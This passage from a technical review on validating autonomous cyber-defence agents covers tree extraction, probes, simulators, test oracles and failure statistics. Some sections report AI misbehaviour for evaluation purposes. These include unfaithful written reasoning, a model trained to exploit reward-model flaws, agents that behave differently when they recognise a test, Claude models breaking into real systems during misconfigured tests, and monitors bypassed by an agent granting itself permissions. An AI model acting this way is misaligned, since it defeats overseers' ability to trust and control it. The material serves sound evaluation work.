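where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the network expects after taking action $a$, and $V(s)$ is what it expects after its own choice. In the opening example, the agent should isolate the radio after a 47% alert out of combat, at a cost of 1 point against 2.4 for leaving it on. The weight is 1.4. In combat, it should leave the radio on at a cost of 2.4, against 10 for cutting it, so the weight is 7.6 and this situation appears in the training data about five times as often.

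Bastani and colleagues obtained trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that scored perfectly on three small control tasks, including a version of the video game Pong. They also tried to prove that the tree for a simplified Pong never loses, but the verifier found a starting position from which it loses. They removed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. That fix is reasonable in a toy game, but most engineers cannot change the environment in which their agent will operate.

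A tree can play well without being faithful to its network. The theorem behind the method limits how much reward the copy can lose compared with the network, but not how often the two choose different actions. It also does not strictly cover trees, for which Bastani and colleagues use an approximation of the procedure they analysed. The cleanest solution is to field the tree and discard the network. Every proof about the tree then applies to the fielded policy, and faithfulness to the network no longer matters.

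An evaluator who inspects the decision tree but fields the network has to measure how often the two agree in new situations. If they agreed at 99% of steps and their disagreements were independent, they would make the same choice at all 100 steps of a patrol only 37% of the time. Disagreements are unlikely to be independent, however, and may cluster in the rare situations that matter most.

Size is another obstacle. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can trace a single decision through one of VIPER's trees but cannot work through a deep tree as a whole. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify trees step by step and rerun the policy after each candidate edit to measure the lost reward. This makes the edits auditable, though a simplified tree can earn the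 same reward while behaving less like the original network. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts rules for actions that vary continuously, such as steering angles, and explicitly trades imitation accuracy against rule size.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports the only attempt covered here to train a decision tree to mimic a cyber-defence agent. The agent's policy was meant to carry over to networks of different shapes, but the tree could not fully represent it because the tree's tests referred to specific machines in one network.

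*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) adds a step in which a language model turns information from the tree into a plain-language explanation. The explanation is easier to read than the tree, but errors can enter both when the tree copies the policy and when the language model describes the tree.

### Probing a network for what it represents

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For agent B, the fact might be whether the attacker controls the navigation computer. A simulator supplies the true answer, so an evaluator can measure the probe's accuracy.

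A probe's high accuracy can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may have learned the answer itself from raw information that passes through the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, guard against this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence of what the network has learned. Second, the network may contain information that has no effect on its output.

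Researchers can address this second problem by changing the network's internal activity and observing the effect on its output. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) did this with a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network never received a board as input, but probes could recover the contents of each square from its internal activity with an error rate below 2%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity so that the probe indicated a different board, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board.

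An evaluator could do the same with agent B by editing the activity to indicate that the navigation computer is compromised and seeing whether the agent becomes more likely to isolate it. If it does, the agent uses that information. But a probe detects only facts that somebody thought to look for, so if a policy also relied on the time of day, nobody would notice unless someone had built a probe for it.

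### Questioning a language-model agent

An evaluator can question an agent built on a language model about its knowledge and the reasons for its actions, which seems to offer a shortcut to validation. Some of the agent's knowledge may also be in plain text, such as instructions, retrieved documents or its own notes, which a reviewer can check much as people once checked rules.

A model's written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to why it gave an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so an evaluator who relied on that reasoning would usually have missed the cause of the answer. Both models are now old, so the percentages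 may not hold for current ones, but the test is easy to repeat on any agent.

It works because the experimenters knew what had influenced the answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used the same idea on a larger scale in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in the system that scored its answers, and trained it to exploit those flaws. Four teams, who knew none of this, then investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data worked out what it was doing. The fourth could only exchange messages with it, and failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the exercise doesn't show how much reading the weights contributed.

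The best available test of any method for reading an agent's knowledge is probably to teach an agent something false and check whether the method reveals it. For example, before trusting a tree or a probe on agent B, an evaluator could train a copy of B in a simulator where alerts from the navigation computer are always false. Failing the test would be a good reason not to rely on the method, though passing would not guarantee that it finds errors nobody planted.

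### Content, behaviour, or a domain and a date

One answer to the NATO group is that people can validate knowledge by reading it and comparing it with the facts. This can expose a mistake before any test triggers it. For example, a reader would notice the swapped radio rules within seconds. This approach requires a readable account of the knowledge, evidence that the account is faithful, and someone who knows the truth. Hand-written rules automatically meet the first two requirements, but a network rarely meets either completely. For new malware, there may be nobody who knows the truth.

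The opposing view is that only behaviour can be validated. On this view, weights have no meaning apart from what they make an agent do, and two agents that always act alike are equally safe whatever is inside them. MYCIN's evaluators judged its behaviour even though they could have read its rules. The weakness of this approach is that evaluators see only a sample of an agent's behaviour, so they cannot confirm that two agents always act alike.

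D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed how serious this is in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but differ in ways the test does not measure. They illustrate it with a standard model of epidemics, in which each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

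$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

This is 0.2 both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ (invented values). Early data cannot distinguish the two models, and both would pass a test on held-out days from the same period. But the first predicts that about 94% of the population will eventually catch the disease, and the second predicts about 51%.

The same thing happens in practice. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and about 2.4 points on pixelated ones. A developer who picked one of the 50 by its ordinary test score would have been choosing its performance on pixelated images more or less at random.

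If the malware in every simulated attack on the vehicle both changes files and sends bursts of traffic, one trained agent might rely on the files and another on the traffic, with identical results on 1,000 patrols. Malware that sends no traffic would defeat only the agent that relies on traffic. A decision tree or a probe might reveal this difference in advance, which is a reason to examine what agents have learned. A test with malware that sends no traffic might also reveal it, but only if the testers thought to include one. Validating agents by their behaviour is therefore still defensible, but only if the tests deliberately separate cues that normally occur together. Examining what the agents have learned is a good way to find out which cues to separate.

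Neither approach deals with knowledge that was true when someone checked it and later became false. Rushby repeats, without vouching for it, a claim that British ships in the 1982 Falklands War did not classify Argentina's incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because the missiles' radar signature identified them as belonging to France, an ally. If the claim is true, a reviewer would have approved that knowledge before the war, and tests against the expected enemy would have confirmed it.

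Knowledge can also become outdated gradually. Yu and colleagues credited part of MYCIN's success to frequent updates. In one case, the recommended drug combination had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. Without updates for a few years, the rules would have remained consistent, but their advice would have become worse.

The vehicle's agent could go wrong through a change of a single number. In the opening example, the detector raised alerts on 10% of clean computers, and an alert meant a 47% chance of compromise. Now suppose that an update to the radio's software makes the detector raise alerts on 40% of clean computers. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance after an alert becomes

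$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.40} \approx 0.18.$$

The agent now loses an average of $0.18 \times 5 \approx 0.9$ points by leaving the computer alone and still loses 1 by isolating it, so it should leave the computer connected. An agent with the old knowledge keeps isolating it. Its weights have not changed, its rules (if any) are still consistent, and it would get the same score on the old test data.

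This supports a third position, that knowledge can be validated only for a stated domain and up to a stated date. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021) reach a similar view in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*. They note that learning methods offer statistical guarantees at best, and that these often assume conditions in use match those in training, which is hardly ever true for a real robot. They also suggest that the traditional demands of verification and validation may conflict with the aims of learning, because they start from a fixed specification, while a learning robot is supposed to cope with situations nobody specified.

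That conclusion seems too pessimistic for the vehicle, because much of the relevant knowledge has an identifiable source. Kott and colleagues describe a version of AICA that learns nothing during a mission and relies on databases loaded beforehand, including the layout of the network it protects. An evaluator can check such a database against the real network on the day of departure and record which changes would make it invalid.

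The record of knowledge inside a trained network has to be less direct. Agent B has no entry for the detector's false-alarm rate that anyone could look up and correct, but the evaluator can record which version of the detector produced the training data and treat the approval of agent B as lapsed when that version changes.

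## Showing that a simulator is good enough to test in

Agent B's 96% mission success rate comes from 1,000 simulated patrols. That figure matters to a crew only if an agent that does well in the simulator also does well on the vehicle. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real performance the *sim-to-real gap*, and an evaluator has to measure it or at least establish an upper bound on it.

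### Simulation, emulation and live trials

A *simulation* replaces the network with a software model. An *emulation* runs real operating systems and security tools on virtual machines, and a *cyber range* is an emulation built for security exercises. CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges, was designed for both simulation and emulation. Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) explain in *CybORG* that each action therefore has two definitions. In simulation, the action is a rule that updates a record of the network's state, while in emulation it is a command that a program sends to a virtual machine, where it can be slow or fail.

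| | Simulation | Emulation | Live trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent acts on | A model of the computers | Real software on virtual machines | The vehicle and its crew |
| Time for 1,000 patrols of 100 minutes | Typically hours or less | 69 days on one copy, plus resets | 69 days on one vehicle, plus repairs |
| What is missing | Delays, failed commands and whatever else nobody modelled | Real crews, real attackers, the vehicle's own hardware | A real enemy, and the freedom to repeat a disaster |

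In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender entirely in emulation, on a network of eight computers. An episode took about eight minutes, and restoring the virtual machines afterwards took 35 to 90 seconds. At that rate, eight copies of the network running for three days can complete at most about 4,000 episodes. Even this network had scripted attackers and computer-generated users, and Du and Kiekintveld leave the move to a production network for future work.

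*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) uses simulation because it needs fewer resources, is simpler to set up and scales better. The paper also notes that defenders in CybORG can't take all the actions that human defenders can.

One way to combine the two is to generate the simulator from the emulator's records. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) does this with the CyGIL system, so nobody has to write a new rule for every action and vulnerability. According to *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), training in the generated simulator takes a fraction of the time needed in emulation, and the agent uses the same actions and observations in both. However, such a simulator covers only events that occurred while the emulator was recording.

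### Valid for what?

No simulator matches the world in every respect, so its validity depends on what someone wants to use it for. Robert Sargent, who wrote some of the standard papers on validating simulations, builds his approach on this point and separates four checks. For the vehicle, they would be:

- Are the assumptions reasonable for this use? The simulator might assume, for example, that isolating a computer takes effect at once.
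- Does the code implement those assumptions correctly?
- Are the data sound, such as the detector's false-alarm rate?
- Do the simulator's outputs match those of the real system, or of an emulation, across the operating domain?

Checking the code is ordinary verification and can find serious faults, such as the penalty for discarded commands in CAGE Challenge 4. Comparing the outputs is usually the most informative check and the most resource-intensive.

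In the simulator, the detector raises false alarms on 10% of clean computers. If an emulation produces 60 alerts in 400 checks of clean computers, its false-alarm rate is 15%. If the true rate were 10%, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/400} = 0.015$, so the emulation's rate is more than three standard errors above 10% and the simulator's rate is wrong.

This error doesn't change the right decision out of combat. At 15%, an alert is still reason enough to isolate a computer, unlike at the 40% in the earlier software update example. But the error makes the simulator understate the number of false alarms on clean computers by a third, so any estimate of how long the crew goes without a radio would be unreliable.

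NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, also has engineers rate several aspects of credibility separately instead of giving a single verdict. These include verification, validation, the origin of the input data and how well the engineers understand the uncertainty in the results. Separate ratings help decision-makers because a simulator can have flawless code but poor data.

Road-vehicle regulators now require something similar. On 24 June 2026, a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. The proposal for the global version of the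 rules, summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), calls for a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, also listed by UNECE, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

A single score can't show that these requirements are met. According to UNECE, the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said in March that they rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service. Regulators who want to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules met in May 2026, and UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points they still had to agree on. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its simulator is good enough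 for each use, and the vehicle's evaluator would have to do the same.

### Errors in the virtual network and errors in the task

When an agent does worse outside the simulator, it helps to know which part of the simulator to fix. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 25 specialists, divides the gap between simulator and reality into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The *modelling gap* comes from turning network defence into a learning task, with its fixed time steps, observations, actions and rewards.

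An agent trained on the real vehicle, with a real crew and real malware, would have no virtualisation gap, but it could still have a large modelling gap. For example, if its designers reduced the detector's reports to one bit per computer, the agent could not tell a failed login from a stolen password file.

Hicks and colleagues warn especially about "magic" observations, which give the agent facts that no real defender could have. A simulator tracks exactly which computers the attacker controls, and a programmer can accidentally pass that information to the agent in one line of code. The agent will then learn to depend on it. Some simulators instead give the agent less information than a human operator would have.

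Time is harder to simulate accurately. In many simulators, the attacker, the users and the defender take turns, and every action lasts one step. On Du and Kiekintveld's emulated network, isolating a computer took less than a second and rebooting one took two to six seconds, and the trained policy learned to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equivalent. It could not have learned that preference in a simulator where both actions took one step.

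An experiment in *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent's results can depend on its observations alone. The researchers wrote one set of 11 events, including five stages of a ransomware attack, and presented it in three log formats. Two scripted agents flagged all five stages in every format, along with three harmless events that looked similar. In the one format that stores a process and its network connection in separate rows, one agent identified the program responsible for only three of the five stages, while the other, which joined the rows, identified it for all five. A test that counted only detections would have scored the two agents as equal, but on the vehicle the weaker one might have detected the attack without identifying which program to stop.

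Hicks and colleagues propose checking the simulator against an emulation or the real system throughout development, comparing observations, the effects of actions and the measures of success. They also advise caution about custom simulators of medium realism, which can add complexity without matching the real network any better. This advice rests more on practitioners' experience than on experiments, but it fits the results that follow.

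### Where the 66% comes from

Du and Kiekintveld argue that defenders should train outside simulators, citing success rates "as low as 66 percent" for policies moved from simulation to emulation. That figure comes from the 2021 CybORG paper and is for attackers, not defenders.

Standen and colleagues trained 21 agents in simulation to take over a Windows server on a network of three machines, including the attacker's own. Every agent learned to do this in the simulator within ten steps. The researchers then ran each agent ten times in emulation, where it used real hacking tools, and 139 of the 210 runs succeeded.

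Almost half of the agents succeeded every time and four never did, so the average of 66% does not mean that any given agent would succeed about two times in three. One agent failed because it left out a command needed to route its attack around a firewall. Standen and colleagues think it had learned to rely on a quirk of the simulator's observations that was missing from the emulator's. They conclude from the consistent failures that the simulation needed improvement.

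So the 66% mostly reflects the share of agents that had learned something true only in the simulator. An evaluator with one agent to approve would learn more from ten runs of that agent than from the average. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) gives more context for the result, noting that about a third of the transfers failed and that the network was small. The result gives very little evidence of how well a defender would transfer to a larger network five years later.

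Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved attacking agents between simulators without retraining them by translating observations and actions into a shared description based on the stages of an attack. An agent won 99.1% of episodes in the simulator it trained in and 47.4% in another. They then trained an extra network to make observations from the two simulators look alike. With this network, the agent won 60.5% of episodes in its training simulator and 45.2% in the other.

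Saika and colleagues present this as a 70% reduction in the gap, from 51.7 points to 15.3. But the gap shrank because the agent got worse in its original simulator, and its results in the new simulator didn't improve. The size of a sim-to-real gap is therefore a poor measure on its own, since an agent that failed everywhere would have no gap.

In a third simulator, whose observations were less like those of the first, the agent won all 20 episodes with the extra network and none without it. It failed without the network because the same position in the list of inputs meant different things in the first and third simulators. Both results concern transfer between simulators, and Saika and colleagues leave full results in emulation for later.

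### A two-hour attack on 37 machines

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports the most thorough test of defending agents covered here. It used a range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, with 37 virtual machines in four subnetworks. Earlier evaluations of learned defenders on realistic networks had used fewer than ten machines. An automated attacker had two hours to break further into the network from a machine it already controlled, while simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files. Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other subnetworks or wait.

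The researchers trained the two learning agents in a simulator for 2 million steps, which would have taken nearly two years on the range at 30 seconds per step. One agent trained on perfect alerts, and the other with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones. The researchers compared both agents with a rule that responded to every alert and with doing nothing, in 134 episodes altogether. They also gave the task to five people with experience in analysing logs.

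The attacker either headed straight for the payroll server (the "guided" setting) or roamed more widely (the "exploratory" setting). The table gives average costs with simulated employees present, so lower numbers are better. Damage is the cost of the machines the attacker took over, and disruption is the cost of the machines the defender shut down or cut off.

| Defender | Guided: damage + disruption | Total | Exploratory: damage + disruption | Total |
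|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,883 + 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 + 0 | 10,875 |
| Respond to every alert | 1,479 + 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 + 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 1,435 + 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 + 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained on noisy alerts | 1,655 + 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 + 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 + 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 + 1,069 | 2,875 |

The agent trained on perfect alerts did worse than the simple rule against both attackers, with or without employees present, while the agent trained on noisy alerts beat the rule in all four conditions. A small change to the simulator therefore determined whether learning was worthwhile. The simulated noise was still lower than the noise on the range. When the researchers ran the range with employees but no attacker, each kind of attack step they tracked had a 3.3% chance of a false alert at every time step, or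 about eight false alerts in two hours. Training at the measured rate might well have improved the results further.

False alarms also explain most of why the agents did worse than people. Against the guided attacker, people allowed more damage than the better agent but caused only about a fifth of the disruption. Against the exploratory attacker, they did better on both measures, and their combined total was a third of the agent's. Only three people faced one attacker and two faced the other, so the exact averages mean little, but even the worst individual total, 3,497, was well below the better agent's average against either attacker.

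Against the guided attacker, doing nothing scored as well as skilled defence and much better than either agent. This attacker took over few valuable machines, and the cost function weighted downtime heavily. By the averages in the table, damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much, relative to disruption, before the better agent outperformed doing nothing. An organisation that would never accept a stolen payroll might decide that the cost function is wrong.

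The researchers report several faults on the range. For several rounds the attacker was broken and barely attacked, and they credited their agents with stopping it until they compared the results with doing nothing and found the fault. An early version of the command that cut off a machine also stopped that machine's alerts from reaching the agent. Simulated employees switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The machine where the attacker started had no monitoring software, by mistake, so no defender on the range could ever expel the attacker, although a defender in the training simulator could.

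Some of these faults are errors in the emulation, and others are features of real networks that the simulator had left out. Real employees do switch machines back on, so disabling that behaviour, as the researchers did, made the experiment cleaner but probably less realistic. An emulator needs validating too, and an easy first step is to run it regularly with no defender, as the researchers began to do each day.

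### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

The Swedish results come from the range alone, so they don't show how far the simulator's scores were off. To find that out, an evaluator has to run the same cases in both places. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, turn such pairs into an estimate of real performance. Their method, SureSim, takes the average from many simulations and corrects it by the average error in a few pairs:

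$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

Here $f_j$ is the result of one of $N$ extra simulations, and $Y_i$ and $f_i$ are the real and simulated results for the same case. (This is the simpler of their two versions. The other also includes the paired simulations in the average.)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 74% of 1,000 simulated patrols. The evaluator runs 50 more patrols both in simulation and in the real world, and the agent succeeds in 72% of the simulated ones and 62% of the real ones. The simulator overstates the success rate by 10 points, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is $0.74 + (0.62 - 0.72) = 0.64$.

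How much the simulations add depends on whether the two results agree patrol by patrol. The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\text{variance of } (Y - f)}{n} + \frac{\text{variance of } f}{N}.$$

With 50 pairs, a difference of 10 points means that the simulator had five more successes. At best, exactly five pairs disagree, each a success in simulation and a failure in reality. The variance of $Y - f$ is then $0.10 - 0.10^2 = 0.09$, and the standard error is

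$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{50} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{1000}} \approx 0.045.$$

But the same averages also fit 23 disagreeing pairs, 14 in one direction and 9 in the other, which is about what chance would produce if a patrol's simulated result were unrelated to its real one. In that case, the variance of $Y - f$ rises to 0.45.

| Evidence | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
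| 50 real trials alone | 0.62 | 0.069 | 0.49 to 0.75 |
| With simulations, 5 pairs disagree | 0.64 | 0.045 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| With simulations, 23 pairs disagree | 0.64 | 0.096 | 0.45 to 0.83 |

With five disagreements, the result is as precise as about 118 real trials. With 23, the evaluator would have done better to throw the simulations away. The break-even point lies between 11 and 13. Running more simulations would not rescue the bad case, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. (These intervals use the normal approximation. SureSim uses a more cautious method that remains valid for small samples.)

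Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and other objects. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than 25%. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was more than 20%. When they left out the hardest of the four starting positions for the second policy, both the correlation and the reduction disappeared. The simulator reproduced the difference between hard and easy positions but not the smaller differences among the easy ones.

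To achieve these modest savings, the researchers used the same random seed for both runs in a pair and averaged the simulated result over many slightly different starting positions. The averaging matters for any policy that draws its actions at random, as KEEP does in CAGE Challenge 4. If an agent had a 62% chance of success on every patrol, decided by its own random draws, single runs in a perfect simulator and in the real world would disagree in $2 \times 0.62 \times 0.38 \approx 47\%$ of pairs, making the simulator look useless.

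For the vehicle, the "real" half of each pair would usually be an emulated patrol. Fifty episodes like the Swedish ones, with half an hour for the network to settle before each, would take a little over five days. The corrected figure would estimate success in the emulator, and evaluators would need a separate argument that it also holds for the vehicle. SureSim also assumes that the pairs and the extra simulations come from the same mix of cases. If the pairs contain only one kind of attacker, the correction applies only to that kind.

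### Agents that recognise a test, and tests that reach real systems

An agent can pass every test and then behave differently in service because it can distinguish testing from service. This can happen without intent to deceive. The CybORG agent that relied on a quirk of the simulator had in effect learned a policy for the simulator only. An agent built on a language model has more clues, since it can read machine names, instructions and file dates, and its training text may include descriptions of how people test such systems.

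Paired real and simulated trials would reveal the difference if the agent believed the real trials were real. If it recognised the emulator as a test too, the paired results would match perfectly, the correction would be zero, and the evaluator would get a narrow interval around an incorrect estimate.

As a precaution, an evaluator can check whether the agent could tell from its observations that it is being tested. Saika and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of two simulators an observation came from, as part of making the two look alike, and the raw observations formed two clearly separate clusters. An evaluator could train a similar classifier on whole patrols from the simulator and from the vehicle's normal operation. If the classifier can tell them apart, the agent could in principle do so too, but even if it can't, a more capable model might still find a difference.

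A more direct check is to vary the clues that the agent is in a test and keep the task the same. Suppose an agent isolates a clean computer in 10 of 200 runs where the machines have names like "test-01", and in 30 of 200 runs where the names look operational. The difference is 10 percentage points, or more than three standard errors, and the attack can't explain it because it was the same in both sets of runs. The 15% rate from the second set is the one to use, though it may still be too low if other clues remain.

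The opposite error is to treat a real system as a simulated one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems. Their instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

Testers have to contain an agent through the network, because telling it that its surroundings are simulated does not contain it and removes a reason for it to be careful. Before every run, they can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and cancel the run if they succeed. A monitor that the agent cannot control can then end the run if any traffic leaves the environment.

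The more closely a test resembles the real vehicle, the less likely the agent is to recognise it as a test. But everyone, including the agent, is also less likely to notice when a command reaches a real radio, so reducing one problem makes the other harder to solve.

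## Searching for failures in simulation and estimating how often they occur

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines three things an evaluator can look for with a good enough simulator. Let $x$ stand for everything in a run that the agent does not control, such as the attacker's moves and the detector's false alerts, and let $p(x)$ be its probability.

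- *Falsification*: find any $x$ that makes the agent break its specification.
- *Most-likely failure analysis*: among all such $x$, find the one with the largest $p(x)$.
- *Failure probability estimation*: find the probability that a run ends in failure.

Even a contrived failure shows Agent B's designers something to fix, but a crew wants to know how often the agent will fail on ordinary patrols. If the evaluator deliberately picks hard cases and reports the share that fail as the failure rate, the figure will be far too high. In a study of driverless cars described below, it would be too high by a factor of about 20,000.

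*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability of failure can serve all three aims, because a map of where failures occur also contains examples and shows which failure is most likely. This works if the evaluator can run enough simulations to build the map, which is hard for a patrol with hundreds of random events.

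### How a test decides that the agent was wrong

Each of these aims requires a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether the behaviour in a test was correct. An oracle for "never cut the radio in combat" takes one line of code, but one for "isolate the right computer" is much harder to write because nobody can write down the right action for every history of alerts.

A tester can avoid the problem by using a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how a given change to the input should affect the agent's behaviour. The tester runs the agent with and without the change and checks whether the rule holds, without needing to know the right action in either run. For example, if every timestamp in the alerts moves forward by an hour, agent B should act as before. A policy that had learned to rely on the time of day would fail this test. Monotonicity, from the section on proofs, is another metamorphic relation.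 If the policy draws its actions at random, the tester has to compare how often it takes each action over many runs. As with the proofs about detector errors, passing does not show that the agent's actions were right.

Another kind of oracle is a monitor that reads the simulator's true state. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitors for a simulated language-model agent that organises medical evacuations. Each action updates a record of where casualty files are, which communication channels are open, who has authorised what, and where aircraft will land. One monitor checks locations, another order and timing, and another the content of messages and cargo lists. The monitors also block forbidden actions before they take effect.

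An agent can break the rules through a series of steps that are each innocent on their own. In one example, the agent requests protective medical markings for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds a mention of ammunition to the cargo list's notes, and then sends the aircraft across. An oracle can detect that the last step is a violation only if it has a record of the markings, the notes and the aircraft's position.

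Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks of this kind and nine harmless sequences. All nine attacks reached the forbidden outcome without monitors, and seven still did with any single monitor. When all three monitors ran together and blocked suspected as well as definite violations, they stopped every attack and blocked nothing harmless. The researchers then generated 400 random variations and again found no missed attacks and no false refusals.

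The random variations also exposed a defect that the handwritten tests had missed. The code looked up permission to share a file under one name when the agent sent the file directly and under another when the agent opened a channel. Nobody had given permission in the handwritten attack, so both lookups correctly failed. But the monitors also refused all 33 of the generated harmless runs, even though somebody had given permission in those.

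In another test, a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, chose the actions. When the researchers inserted a malicious instruction into its input, the model reached the forbidden outcome in 6 of 12 runs without blocking and in none of 12 with blocking. A larger experiment used a scripted planner that did not account for the rules. Over 400 episodes, blocking cut violations from 77% to zero, but the share of casualty records delivered fell from 100% to 85%. Deliveries failed only when the planner could not reach a permitted facility. A test that scored only deliveries would have ranked the agent without monitors higher.

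An oracle can also have gaps. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could put a casualty file in a forbidden place without triggering the location check. The agent could also grant itself the permission that a rule required. If such a monitor decides what counts as a failure, these runs are recorded as passes. The remedy was to aim every tool that can place a file at a forbidden place and require a refusal. For the vehicle, the evaluator would list every command that can silence the radio, including those that restore it or change its network settings, and confirm that the monitor reports each one in combat.

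### Learning an oracle from runs that went well

When nobody can write the rules down, a tester can start from examples of success. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) take this approach in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* to test an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Their program merges screenshots from a few successful runs into one graph and finds the essential states, which every route to the end must pass through. These include the search window but not a loading screen that appears in only some runs. A new run passes if it includes all the essential states in order and ends in the right one.

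The researchers built the oracle from three successful runs of a task that used a code editor add-on, then tested it on 25 more. Eleven of these were successful, 11 failed because the researchers had left the add-on out of the product, and three failed because the agent made a mistake. The oracle correctly classified all 25 as passes or failures, but it was worse at finding the cause of a failure, identifying 8 of the 11 product faults and one of the three agent errors.

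Sharma and colleagues report that the agent's own verdicts were only 82.2% accurate. That figure must be an average or come from other runs, because no whole number out of 25 runs equals 82.2%. The size of the oracle's advantage is therefore uncertain.

A missing add-on is also easy to notice. With only three runs, a harmless step that occurs in 80% of good runs has a 51% chance of occurring in all three and being labeled "essential", which would cause false alarms later. A more serious problem for the vehicle is that the oracle allows any extra steps, so an agent that cleaned the radio computer correctly but wiped the navigation computer on the way would pass. Such an oracle therefore also needs a monitor for harm.

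### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose the oracle is sound and the agent fails on a fraction $p$ of patrols. The chance of $n$ patrols in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the evaluator needs enough patrols that an agent with a rate of $p$ would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

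For a rate of one in a thousand, this gives $n = 2{,}995$. A handy approximation is $3/p$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free patrols needed | Time on one vehicle, at 100 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 21 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 208 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 570 years |

Agent B never cut the radio in combat in its 1,000 simulated patrols. Solving the formula for the failure rate, the evaluator can claim only that this happens in fewer than about 0.3% of patrols. If only 200 of the patrols included combat, the upper limit rises to about 1.5% of combat patrols. Kekatos and colleagues have a much weaker result from their nine handwritten attacks. They calculate that zero misses out of nine is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 29.9%.

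The test can also reject a good agent. An agent that fails on 1 patrol in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 patrols. An evaluator can reduce this risk by allowing one failure in a longer test of about 4,740 patrols. The evaluator has to choose the longer test before starting, because extending a test until the agent passes does not establish 95% confidence.

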